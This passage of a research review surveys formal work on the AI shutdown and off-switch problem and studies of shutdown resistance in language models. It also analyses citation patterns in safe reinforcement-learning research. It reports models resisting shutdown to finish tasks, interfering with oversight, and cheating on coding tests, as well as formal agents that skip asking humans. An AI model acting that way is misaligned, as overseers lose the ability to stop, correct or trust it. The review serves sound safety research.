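Thorstad mainly criticizes the use of shutdown theorems as evidence that AI could destroy humanity. People often object that someone could simply switch off a dangerous machine, and the theorems seem to show that this would be hard. Thorstad replaces Thornley's problem with a narrower one, the "catastrophic shutdown problem". The task is to create a competent agent that, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, shuts down if people ask it to and does not try to stop them from asking. The agent is allowed to encourage people to shut it down, since that could be good in such a situation.

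Thorstad then argues that Thornley's first theorem does not show this problem to be hard, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but still drop it when its owner says so. A request to shut down could change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that staying on would be dangerous, so the agent may expect a worse outcome if it does. And an agent that cares about what people want will no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button, because tampering would now mean defying them. Losing that indifference breaks one of the theorem's six conditions.

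Thorstad makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramár, who assumed that every goal consistent with an agent's training is equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might easily steal an albino snake because it had never seen one. Thorstad argues that modern systems generalize to new cases much better than this, though not perfectly.

These are good objections to treating the theorems as evidence of a likely catastrophe, since the theorems do not show that agents will ignore an urgent warning. The objections are less useful to designers because they assume an agent that cares about human wishes and understands the warning. Such an agent already has much of what it needs to be safe, whereas corrigibility was meant to work when the agent's goals had turned out wrong, as they had in Carey's faulty robot.

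Thorstad's point about evidence is also the reasoning behind the off-switch game. Sven Neth challenged that reasoning in "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), giving two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer.

The agent might not value learning. The standard theorem on the value of free information applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Suppose the household robot can ask whether its owner needs the old papers and then decide for itself, but expects to misunderstand the answer half the time. Asking is then worth 1, while throwing the papers out immediately is worth 2, so the robot does not ask.

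The other reason is that a value-learning agent may not be certain to learn what people want. The owner's decision is good evidence only if she knows what is in the stack and chooses accordingly. Neth's argument goes beyond the mistakes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered, because designers cannot assume that a capable agent will trust human decisions as a guide to human preferences. Thorstad cites Neth in a footnote but does not answer the argument.

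### Where the philosophers came from

When "The Shutdown Problem" came out, Thornley was at the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same Oxford faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper lists funding from the Forethought Foundation, AI Alignment Awards and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. It therefore counts as safety-motivated, even though it appeared in a philosophy journal.

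Thornley had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by the time the training experiment was published. His co-authors were Alexander Roman (New College of Florida), Christos Ziakas (Imperial College London), Leyton Ho (Brown University) and Louis Thomson (independent). None of them lists a safety organisation as an affiliation, but they thank two programmes, the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, for helping to start the project.

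Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft of their paper on the Alignment Forum in 2023, as part of a series for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship. Goldstein was then at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at Australian Catholic University, and Robinson was at the Australian National University.

Thorstad is a critic of the field but published the paper on power-seeking in the same working paper series as Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is a preprint and has not been published in a journal.

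Neth, at the University of Pittsburgh, is the author most likely to be a newcomer. Neth had already written about when a rational agent should refuse free information, and that work applied naturally to the off-switch game.

*Philosophical Studies* published the papers by Thornley, Goldstein and Robinson, and Neth in the same volume. Thorstad's reference list includes nine articles on AI from that volume, five of them on consecutive pages, which suggests the journal had planned a collection. The journal gave the shutdown problem a readership among philosophers that the 2015 AAAI workshop could not. But two of the three shutdown papers had support from a safety organisation before publication, so their authors' interest in the problem did not begin with the journal.

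## 2025–2026: New formal models and tests on language models

Sven Neth had pointed out that an owner's decision is good evidence only if she knows the relevant facts. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) modeled a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI may each know something the other doesn't. They proved that even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to act without asking her.

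### Private information

Each player sees only part of a randomly chosen state of the world. The rest is the same as in the original game. The AI can act at once (which stands for disabling the off switch), switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision, and both players receive the same payoff.

In the main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

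| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. The user gives the same answers as before, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. At worst, old code run without asking fails harmlessly.

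Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always wait if its observations add nothing to the human's, as in the original game. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, it never needs to wait. They also found that the AI may wait less often when the human learns more, or when the AI learns less. In one example, a variant of the file example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, it asks about one kind of code and runs the other kind at once, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

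### Why communication can reduce deference

One remedy is to let the assistant tell the user what it knows. In the main example, it could say which code it had, ask every time, and get an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an AI that can report everything it has observed can always defer. But if it can send only a few different messages, it may defer less than if it could send none.

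For example, suppose an assistant has found one of three software updates, A, B or C, and only the assistant knows which. Only the owner knows which of three machines she is using. The nine combinations are equally likely, and not installing the update is worth 0.

| | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | −2 | 5 | 2 |
| Laptop | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| Server | −5 | −5 | −1 |

Without messages, the assistant does best by asking every time. The owner agrees on the desktop and laptop but refuses on the server, which gives an average payoff of 10/9. If the assistant installed C without asking, the average would fall to 9/9, because C does slight damage on the server.

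Now suppose the assistant can attach one of two signals to its question. It uses one for A and the other for B, so the owner can refuse A on the desktop and B on the laptop. That leaves no signal for C. If the assistant asks about C with the signal for A, the owner can't tell A from C, and the average is 12/9. If it installs C without asking, the average is 13/9, so the assistant asks less often with two signals than with none. With a third signal, it would ask every time again and the average would be 14/9.

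The effect can be much larger than in this example. Garber and colleagues proved that one extra message can turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does.

The AI in these examples avoids the off switch only when that raises the human's payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one they want. This argument is reasonable, since the 2015 paper on corrigibility also dealt with goals that designers had specified wrongly. The model has only one round, and asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice.

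They also considered a human who doesn't think about what the AI's question reveals. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the AI might have a reason to keep her less informed.

The paper by Garber and colleagues appeared in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025. All six authors, including Stuart Russell, list CHAI as their affiliation. Linus Luu is also an alumnus of MATS, a Berkeley programme that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, according to its page on the paper. The paper extends the off-switch game, which also came from CHAI and which Russell also co-wrote. One of the new paper's central results, that better information never lowers the best achievable payoff, follows from a 2010 theorem by the game theorists Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya.

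### Learning preferences from choices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, kept the human's knowledge complete and changed how the robot learns about her. In a signalling game, a standard model in economics, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the message is a list of the human's choices. In their example, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in her risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. It can then use a new recipe, keep the old one, or ask her.

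The robot estimates her tastes with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also measures how uncertain each estimate is. She sometimes makes mistakes, mostly between recipes that she likes about equally. Suppose the robot estimates that the new recipe is better by m, with variance s², and that her judgement of each recipe has noise with variance σ². Compared with keeping the old recipe, using the new one at once is worth m, and asking is worth

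m Φ(m/D) + (s²/D) φ(m/D), where D = √(s² + 2σ²)

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. With m = 1 and σ = 1, the robot's best choice depends on s:

| Robot's uncertainty (s) | Value of using the recipe at once | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | Use it |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | Use it |
| 2 | 1 | 1.26 | Ask |

As in the original game, a robot with no uncertainty does not defer to someone who makes mistakes, and a little uncertainty may not be enough to make it defer. But here the robot gets its beliefs from data, whereas in the original game it started with them.

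Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Robots that tracked uncertainty sometimes asked, and it made little difference which of three tracking methods they used. Benavoli and colleagues conclude from this that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. They acknowledge that their model assumes the human and the robot start with the same beliefs about the human's possible tastes, which is unlikely in practice. The simulation adds little to the argument, since the formula already implies that a robot with s = 0 never asks.

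The paper suggests that the off-switch game interested some researchers outside the safety institutions. Alessio Benavoli works at Trinity College Dublin, and Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon work at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano. None of them lists a safety organisation as an affiliation. They published the paper at ISIPTA 2025, a symposium on imprecise probabilities, where most of the audience would have come for other topics. Only three of the paper's 42 references concern AI safety or the off switch, while 11 are to work by at least one of the three researchers, mostly on probability and on learning from choices.

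They nonetheless give safety as their motive, writing that a machine that prevents people from switching it off "poses a serious threat", so the paper counts as safety-motivated by the definition used here. Like the Lausanne group that extended safe interruptibility, they seem to have taken up the problem independently. The paper shows that the game reached specialists in decision theory, but it does not use reinforcement learning and so is not evidence about it.

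### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

The off-switch game applies only to an AI that is trying to satisfy a human's preferences. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first posted on 17 October 2025, proposed a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. The method has three steps:

1. The designers let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
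2. They make the agent care only about its immediate reward. That reward is a prediction of how much the agent would earn in the long run under its original goal, so it still favours good plans.
3. They calculate the prediction as if the agent had refused all updates, whether or not it does, and add a small bonus for accepting them.

In symbols, the reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a and refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates

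and the same without δ if it refuses. Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal, and δ is the bonus.

Consider again the robot vacuum cleaner whose owner may switch it off after three of its ten rooms, unless it spends a round blocking the dock. The values are now:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dock alone and refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
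| Block the dock and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block the dock and accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Leave the dock alone and accept shutdown | 6.5 | **10 + δ** |

The robot leaves the dock alone and stops when its owner asks. It also has no reason to provoke her into pressing the switch, because it gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not she presses it.

Hudson proved that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until somebody requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal would perform better by the original's standards. The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, and that an action's consequences don't depend on which goal led the agent to choose it. Preventing an update must also have some downside for the agent, since otherwise the agent might prevent one by chance. Thornley makes a similar assumption about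 the downside of resisting shutdown in the argument about neutral agents.

The transformed agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it. Like the safely interruptible warehouse robot, it therefore has no reason to prepare for a scheduled shutdown.

The fourth of the 2015 requirements is that new agents also accept shutdown. To meet it, Hudson adds a large penalty for creating agents that don't. The designers must know in advance which actions would create such agents, and Hudson leaves defining those actions in general to later work. The extension therefore meets the requirement only by assuming that someone can solve a large part of the problem.

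Hudson tested the method in two small grids, one adapted from DeepMind's off-switch world. In the adapted grid, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, and agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other grid, a large reward for receiving updates worked nearly as well as the transformation.

Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in their instructions, and interference with oversight fell from 73% of runs to 1%. With either goal, the models cheated in about nine of ten runs on a coding task that they could pass only by cheating. The experiment shows that language models can follow a description of the goal, but Hudson did not test how they would behave after being trained on it.

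*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto and an organisation called Principled Agents, is listed among the 2026 posters at ICML, one of the leading machine-learning conferences. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the work, and Hudson did much of it while visiting CHAI, so it counts as safety-motivated. A plainer account, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, is on the Alignment Forum.

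### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds directly on the game by Garber and colleagues. Instead of changing how the agent evaluates one goal, Aran Nayebi gives it five, with weights that make the safety goals outweigh the task. The theorem sets minimum gaps between the weights, and these are one possible choice:

| Goal | Weight |
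|---|---|
| Wait for human approval | 34 |
| Keep the off switch working | 23 |
| Say only what is true | 22 |
| Avoid lasting side effects | 21 |
| Do the task | 1 |

The agent scores 1 on the top goal if it waits and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off, so waiting gains it 2 × 34 = 68. The truthfulness score also runs from −1 to 1, and the side-effect penalty from 0 to 1. If the task score also runs from −1 to 1, these three together could favour acting by at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 2 = 67, so the agent waits.

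In the file example, such an assistant would always ask. Nayebi's version of the game also lets the assistant send messages, so it could tell the user which code it had and earn 2 on average instead of 1. But the single-round theorem is close to a restatement of the design, since an agent that gains most by asking will ask.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that have learned the five goals imperfectly. The theorem's printed conditions require a safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin can be no larger than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value the next step less than a ninth as much as the present one, whereas resistance to shutdown is mainly a concern with patient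 agents. The bound on failures is also weak, because at γ = 0.1 it multiplies the agent's errors, measured relative to the safety margins, by more than a billion over ten rounds.

New agents are corrigible in this model because Nayebi specifies that they inherit the same five goals. Nayebi proved that no program can decide in every case whether an agent that somebody has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Nayebi also showed that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

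Nayebi calls the work the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". Holtman and Hudson also make broad claims for their designs, and all three rely on strong assumptions about the agents that an agent might build.

Nayebi is in Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and its neuroscience and robotics institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, the Foresight Institute and the Burroughs Wellcome Fund funded the work. The AI Security Institute is a government body concerned with risks from advanced AI, so the paper counts as safety-motivated. Nayebi presented it at the AAAI Machine Ethics workshop in Singapore in January 2026, so it has about the same standing as the 2015 paper on corrigibility. By then the main conference had a special track on AI alignment, which accepted another of Nayebi's papers.

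### Tests on language models

Other researchers began to test whether language models accept shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cites ten studies of shutdown resistance and related failures of oversight from 2024 to 2026. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published one of these studies, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They found that some models resist shutdown to finish a task.

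Biyani and colleagues tested seven models and found that between 0% and 11.7% of responses failed to comply with a genuine shutdown request, depending on the model and type of task. Their preprint came out in October 2026. Param Biyani lists MATS as an affiliation. The other authors include Elliott Thornley, now at the National University of Singapore, and Christos Ziakas, who also worked with Thornley on the earlier training experiment.

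These experiments do not show that the models want to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined one of Palisade's test environments using Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the team clearly instructed the model to prioritize accepting shutdown. However, some agents in tests by Biyani and colleagues failed to comply even after verifying that a shutdown request was genuine, so ambiguity about who sent the request can't explain every case.

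*ShutdownMod* cites much of the older theory, including work by Omohundro, Soares and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Holtman, and Turner and colleagues. It cites these papers as reasons to expect resistance or as examples of proposed remedies. Each test consists of a task, a recording of an agent working on it, the model being tested, a shutdown request, and the point in the recording where the request arrives. The result is the percentage of responses that fail to comply. *ShutdownMod* does not use the older papers' formalisms, and has no utility function, interruption scheme or model of what the human knows, so it is not an extension of any of the older formal papers by the definition used here.

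Soares and colleagues had listed obeying a shutdown command and having no incentive to prevent one as separate requirements, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they test only obedience. They also planted unauthorized shutdown requests in the data that agents read during a task. Without a way to verify the sender, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests. Hudson's definition of corrigibility excludes these requests because it counts only updates that arrive through designated channels, but it assumes that the agent can identify those channels.

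## How often reinforcement-learning research cites this work

Biyani and colleagues cite most of the older shutdown papers without building on them. A citation index counts their references the same as those of Garber and colleagues, who proved new theorems about the off-switch game. Citation totals are therefore a poor test of the claim that mainstream reinforcement-learning groups ignored this work, though they roughly indicate how many people have read it.

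### Citation counts

The website Longterm Wiki lists 183 citations for "The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). It doesn't say which index the count comes from or when it was made, but its copy of the paper's abstract is from February 2026. If the count is about as old, the paper has gained roughly 20 citations a year since the preprint came out in November 2016. A similar site lists 28 citations for the EPFL paper on interrupting groups of agents. Google Scholar lists about 5,000 for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that Dario Amodei and colleagues also published in 2016. Google Scholar counts theses and other documents that many indexes leave out, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

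The figure of 183 may be too low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the paper in three forms (preprint, workshop paper and conference paper), and an index that treats these as different papers will split the citations. Longterm Wiki also wrongly lists Smitha Milli as a co-author, apparently confusing the paper with the later one on obedient robots.

The site marks four of the 183 citations as "influential". The index Semantic Scholar uses the same label when its software estimates that a citing paper relies heavily on the cited one. At least four papers, by Wängberg and colleagues, Garber and colleagues, Benavoli and colleagues, and Nayebi, have proved something new about the game or built on it, though these may not be the four the site marked. None came from a mainstream reinforcement-learning group as defined here. Nayebi, who works in a machine learning department but had safety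 funding, comes closest.

Career totals are even harder to interpret. Rankless' September 2025 profile *Laurent Orseau*, which uses data from the open index OpenAlex, lists 265 citations for 17 papers, about 16 each. It has no separate figure for "Safely Interruptible Agents", and it counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, which leaves out many recent citations.

The profile lists "Reinforcement Learning in Robotics" as the main subject of the papers citing Orseau, with eight papers, followed by two other subjects with four each. It gives the same three subjects and numbers for Orseau's own papers. The list of citing subjects is probably a copy of the list of Orseau's subjects, so it is not evidence that roboticists read the work on interruption.

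To test the claim of neglect, someone would have to check each citing paper for who wrote it, who funded it and how it used the earlier result. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, warn that citations measure at best "the amount of discussion about a paper". They also found that papers on peripheral topics, such as self-driving cars, can dominate a ranking because they have a wider audience.

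### Two reference lists

Surveys are quicker to check because their authors try to cover a whole field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), covers about 20 years of research on methods, theory and applications. They work at universities in Munich, Beijing, London and Shanghai, and the European Union partly funded the review. Their preprint, which they updated after the release of ChatGPT, has 331 references.

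*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) has about 120 references in the version dated 30 April 2026. Four of its authors are at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and one is at Meta. None of the five lists a safety organisation as an affiliation, so they count as mainstream.

| Work | Cited by Gu and colleagues? | Cited by Kushwaha and colleagues? |
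|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Yes | Yes |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Yes | No |
| *Parenting* | Yes | No |
| "Corrigibility" | No | No |
| "Safely Interruptible Agents" | No | No |
| "The Off-Switch Game" | No | No |
| The EPFL paper on groups of agents | No | No |
| The paper on modified-action MDPs | No | No |
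| The power-seeking theorems of 2021 and 2022 | No | No |

Both groups had read some work on AI safety, as MIRI or CHAI use the term. At least eight of the older survey's 331 references belong to that literature, including papers on AI debate and on learning rewards from human feedback. Two are about assistance games: the original CIRL paper and a later one on robots that serve several people, whose authors include Hadfield-Menell and Russell. *Parenting* describes an agent that learned from human preferences to leave the button alone in DeepMind's off-switch world.

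Gu and colleagues also cite 13 papers with Pieter Abbeel as an author, on subjects from helicopter aerobatics to constrained learning, but they do not cite "The Off-Switch Game." Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on self-driving cars that Anca Dragan co-wrote. Both groups knew of researchers behind the off-switch game, so obscurity is not a good explanation for leaving it out.

In their survey, Gu and colleagues cite CIRL for a definition of safety, under which agents are safe if they obey human desires, and again for the idea that a robot can learn a user's reward by cooperating with the user. They mention *AI Safety Gridworlds* as a benchmark. In another survey, Kushwaha and colleagues write that the gridworlds test whether agents cope with badly specified goals and avoid side effects, but they don't mention there that one of these worlds contains an off switch.

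Two surveys are far too few to estimate how often the field cites the theory. Even if half of all surveys cited "Safely Interruptible Agents", two chosen at random would both omit it a quarter of the time. These two also aren't independent, since Kushwaha and colleagues cite the earlier review by Gu and colleagues and call it extensive. Gu and colleagues say they had to leave out some good work for lack of space, and the journal version of their review, published in December 2024, may have a different reference list.

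A search of surveys on safe reinforcement learning would also miss interest in neighbouring fields. For example, a survey of causal machine learning discusses modified-action MDPs, and aviation engineers wrote the clearest extension from outside the safety groups, the drone paper by Conrad and colleagues. The two reference lists therefore support only the conclusion that researchers could know a good deal about AI safety, and about the people working on it, and still write a long survey of safe reinforcement learning without citing the main papers on shutdown.

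### Larger studies of the literature

Bibliometric studies cover many more papers, but none was designed to measure interest in corrigibility. The largest, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

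They linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. They found that about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 85.8%, and removing 200 raised it to 89.7%.

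The 83.1% figure seems to leave out everyone who had written on both safety and ethics, though they made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. That implies about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. Collaborations within a field are therefore 491 of 591, or 83.1%, without counting anyone who wrote on both. The two fields are probably less separate than that figure suggests.

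A gap between safety and ethics does not imply a gap between safety and reinforcement learning. The study excluded reinforcement-learning papers without any of its keywords, so it cannot measure how isolated safety researchers are from the people who wrote them. It could even hide a connection between the two fields. Prasad Tadepalli had worked on reinforcement learning since the 1990s before co-writing two papers on power-seeking. If those were Tadepalli's only papers to pass the filters, and neither contained an ethics keyword, the study would classify Tadepalli only as a safety researcher.

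The study also misses most of the papers on shutdown. It starts in 2020, and its 12 conferences include NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI but not UAI or IJCAI. These limits exclude "Corrigibility", "Safely Interruptible Agents", "The Off-Switch Game" and the EPFL paper. Only four of the main formal papers fall within its scope: the two on power-seeking, the one on modified-action MDPs, and the one on the partially observable off-switch game.

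Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they consider citations noisy and hard to interpret. Co-authorship is a sensible measure of collaboration, but ideas can spread without collaboration. Benavoli and colleagues extended the off-switch game, and Conrad and colleagues extended safe interruptibility, without a co-author from any safety organisation. Such papers would look like a sign of separation in a co-authorship network, although they are the best evidence that outsiders took an interest.

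A map based on citations would suit the question better. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has one that groups scientific papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses this map to find clusters with a substantial number of papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. The analysts took these three categories from recent summaries of progress in AI safety and left other areas to future work.

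Corrigibility was not one of the categories, though CIRL could come under reward learning. The same method could show whether papers on shutdown cluster with ordinary reinforcement learning or with other work on AI risk. But so few papers might not form their own cluster, and if they shared one with thousands of reinforcement-learning papers, that would not mean reinforcement-learning researchers had read them.

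Riedel and Deibel's database does include corrigibility, which they list among the topics of technical safety research. They tried to collect every formal paper from 17 organisations with a safety focus between 2016 and 2020, along with some work from elsewhere. Their figures for technical papers might suggest that the subject was spreading:

| Year | From safety organisations | From elsewhere | Share from elsewhere |
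|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 73 | 19 | 21% |
| 2020 | 50 | 32 | 39% |

However, Riedel and Deibel did not search for outside papers systematically, and they could not explain the fall in papers from safety organisations. They suggest that the pandemic, delays in finding recent papers, or a move towards blog posts may have contributed. Their collection of blog posts grew from 125 to 161 over the same period, but they describe their coverage as haphazard.

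They also left out any paper that "would likely have been written even in the absence of TAI-safety concerns" (TAI is transformative AI). The rule makes sense for a database meant to help donors and safety researchers, but it excludes the papers that could disprove the claim of neglect. It would exclude the drone paper, for instance, because Conrad and colleagues were concerned with flight safety. The papers that the table lists as coming from elsewhere are therefore by people who worked outside the safety organisations but shared their concerns.

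A co-authorship study that doctoral students in the social sciences circulated for comment in 2026 has a similar limit. They picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, partly from reading lists by CHAI and other specialists, to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. Their sample therefore cannot show what researchers outside the field were reading. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network, and institutions were only slightly more likely to collaborate with others of their own type. People who had worked at more than one kind of institution connected much of this network. Dragan and Abbeel, whose careers connect Berkeley with commercial laboratories, fit this pattern.

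### Safety as a constraint

None of these sources records why somebody did not cite a paper, so the possible reasons have to be judged by how well they fit what researchers did cite. The best supported is that "safe" has a different meaning in most reinforcement-learning research. Kushwaha and colleagues call the constrained Markov decision process the field's "prevalent formalism", and Gu and colleagues write that researchers often model safe reinforcement learning this way. The model adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary one. The agent then has to find the policy π that

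maximises J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward and C(π) the expected total cost. The cost might be the number of collisions, the force on a robot's joints, or the dose of a drug.

The robot vacuum cleaner shows how this could apply to an off switch. The robot can expect 9 points if it blocks the charging dock and 6.5 if it leaves the dock alone. Suppose its designers assign a cost of 1 to blocking the dock and set the limit at 0.1. The best policy within the limit blocks the dock one time in ten, at random, and earns

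0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.75 points

on average. A limit of 0 would stop the robot from blocking the dock at all.

Many algorithms look for such a policy by giving the cost a weight λ. The robot maximises reward minus λ times cost, while the algorithm raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. In this example, λ settles around 2.5, where the two choices are equally good for the robot because 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. If the designers know all the probabilities in a small problem, they can calculate the best policy exactly by linear programming.

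This works if the designers can list everything the robot must not do. But the robot still earns more if it keeps running. Suppose it can spend a round wiping its wheels on the hall carpet so the owner never notices the paint. It can then clean nine rooms and earn 9 points without breaking a constraint, because nobody thought to forbid wiping its wheels. Soares and colleagues made the same objection to penalties for deception. Corrigibility researchers look for agents that have no reason to search for such gaps, while researchers who study constraints mostly take the list of constraints as given.

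Carey and Everitt's constrained optimisation combines the two approaches, but its conditions are harder to specify than a limit on collisions. Kushwaha and colleagues treat this kind of problem as a separate subject, describing work on alignment and reward specification as "complementary" to safe reinforcement learning. None of their five open problems is about whether an agent accepts being stopped. One concerns agents whose policies become unsafe when the world changes. In their account, the agent itself must notice and correct this, whereas a corrigible agent would also let people do so.

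Some standard ideas about safety favour agents that avoid shutdown. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a way to enforce a rule that the agent must never break. Any violation brings a heavy penalty and sends the agent to a failure state it cannot leave. An engineer who modelled an emergency stop this way would train the agent to avoid the stop. That is useful if the agent can avoid the stop only by driving carefully, but dangerous if it can also jam the stop signal.

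Gu and colleagues list another definition, from a 2012 paper by Teodor Moldovan and Abbeel, under which an agent is safe if it can always return to any state it has visited. The definition suits a rover that must not drive into a ditch. But taken literally, it makes permanent shutdown unsafe, because a robot that stays off cannot return to an earlier state. The 2012 paper appeared four years before "The Off-Switch Game", which Abbeel also co-wrote.

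The difference in meaning doesn't fully explain the missing citations, because research on constraints also involves overriding an agent's actions. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safety filters that check each action before it happens. In a self-driving car, the filter ensures a safe distance from other vehicles, and in a hospital, it rejects doses that are too high. Both surveys also cite work on "shielding", in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions. Kushwaha and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper by William Saunders and colleagues in which a person does the blocking.

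These are all modified actions in Langlois and Everitt's sense, so their results apply directly to an agent that learns behind a safety filter. Engineers who use such filters would have a practical reason to know whether their algorithm ignores the filter or learns to get round it. The two surveys do not cite the theory of interruption, although it could have helped mainstream researchers with their own problems.

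### Other explanations

Where the papers were published explains very little about whether the two surveys cite them. Neither survey cites "Corrigibility", a workshop paper, but they also omit the fully reviewed papers at UAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS, including the one by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Yet the two safety papers that both surveys cite, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, appear in their reference lists as preprints.

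The same four people wrote the CIRL and off-switch game papers in the same year, but Gu and colleagues cite only the CIRL paper. CIRL offers a general way for a robot to learn what a person wants, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives researchers environments for testing their own algorithms, while the off-switch game paper offers a theorem about one decision. Reinforcement-learning researchers may adopt methods and benchmarks more readily than results about what an ideal agent would do, though this is a conjecture based on very few papers.

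*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may also have influenced which parts of the subject they took up. Roytburg and Miller summarise its agenda as five problems: avoiding side effects, preventing agents from exploiting flaws in their rewards, supervising agents efficiently, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. None of these is specifically about interruption or shutdown. A researcher who learned about AI safety from this agenda could easily go on to safe exploration, and from there to constraints, without coming across the papers on shutdown. That fits the wide gap in citations and both surveys' citing the agenda.

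Researchers may also have thought the problem was already solved, because Orseau and Armstrong's abstract gives reassuring results for Q-learning and Sarsa. This may be why few people extended the paper, but it is a weaker reason for not citing it, since a survey of safe reinforcement learning would have good cause to mention that one of the field's best-known algorithms already has a safety property.

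The result also did not cover the methods that many of these researchers use. Kushwaha and colleagues give a prominent place to constrained policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left such methods as an open question, so anyone who read that far would have found a problem about their own algorithms. The explanation therefore works only for people who read just the abstract.

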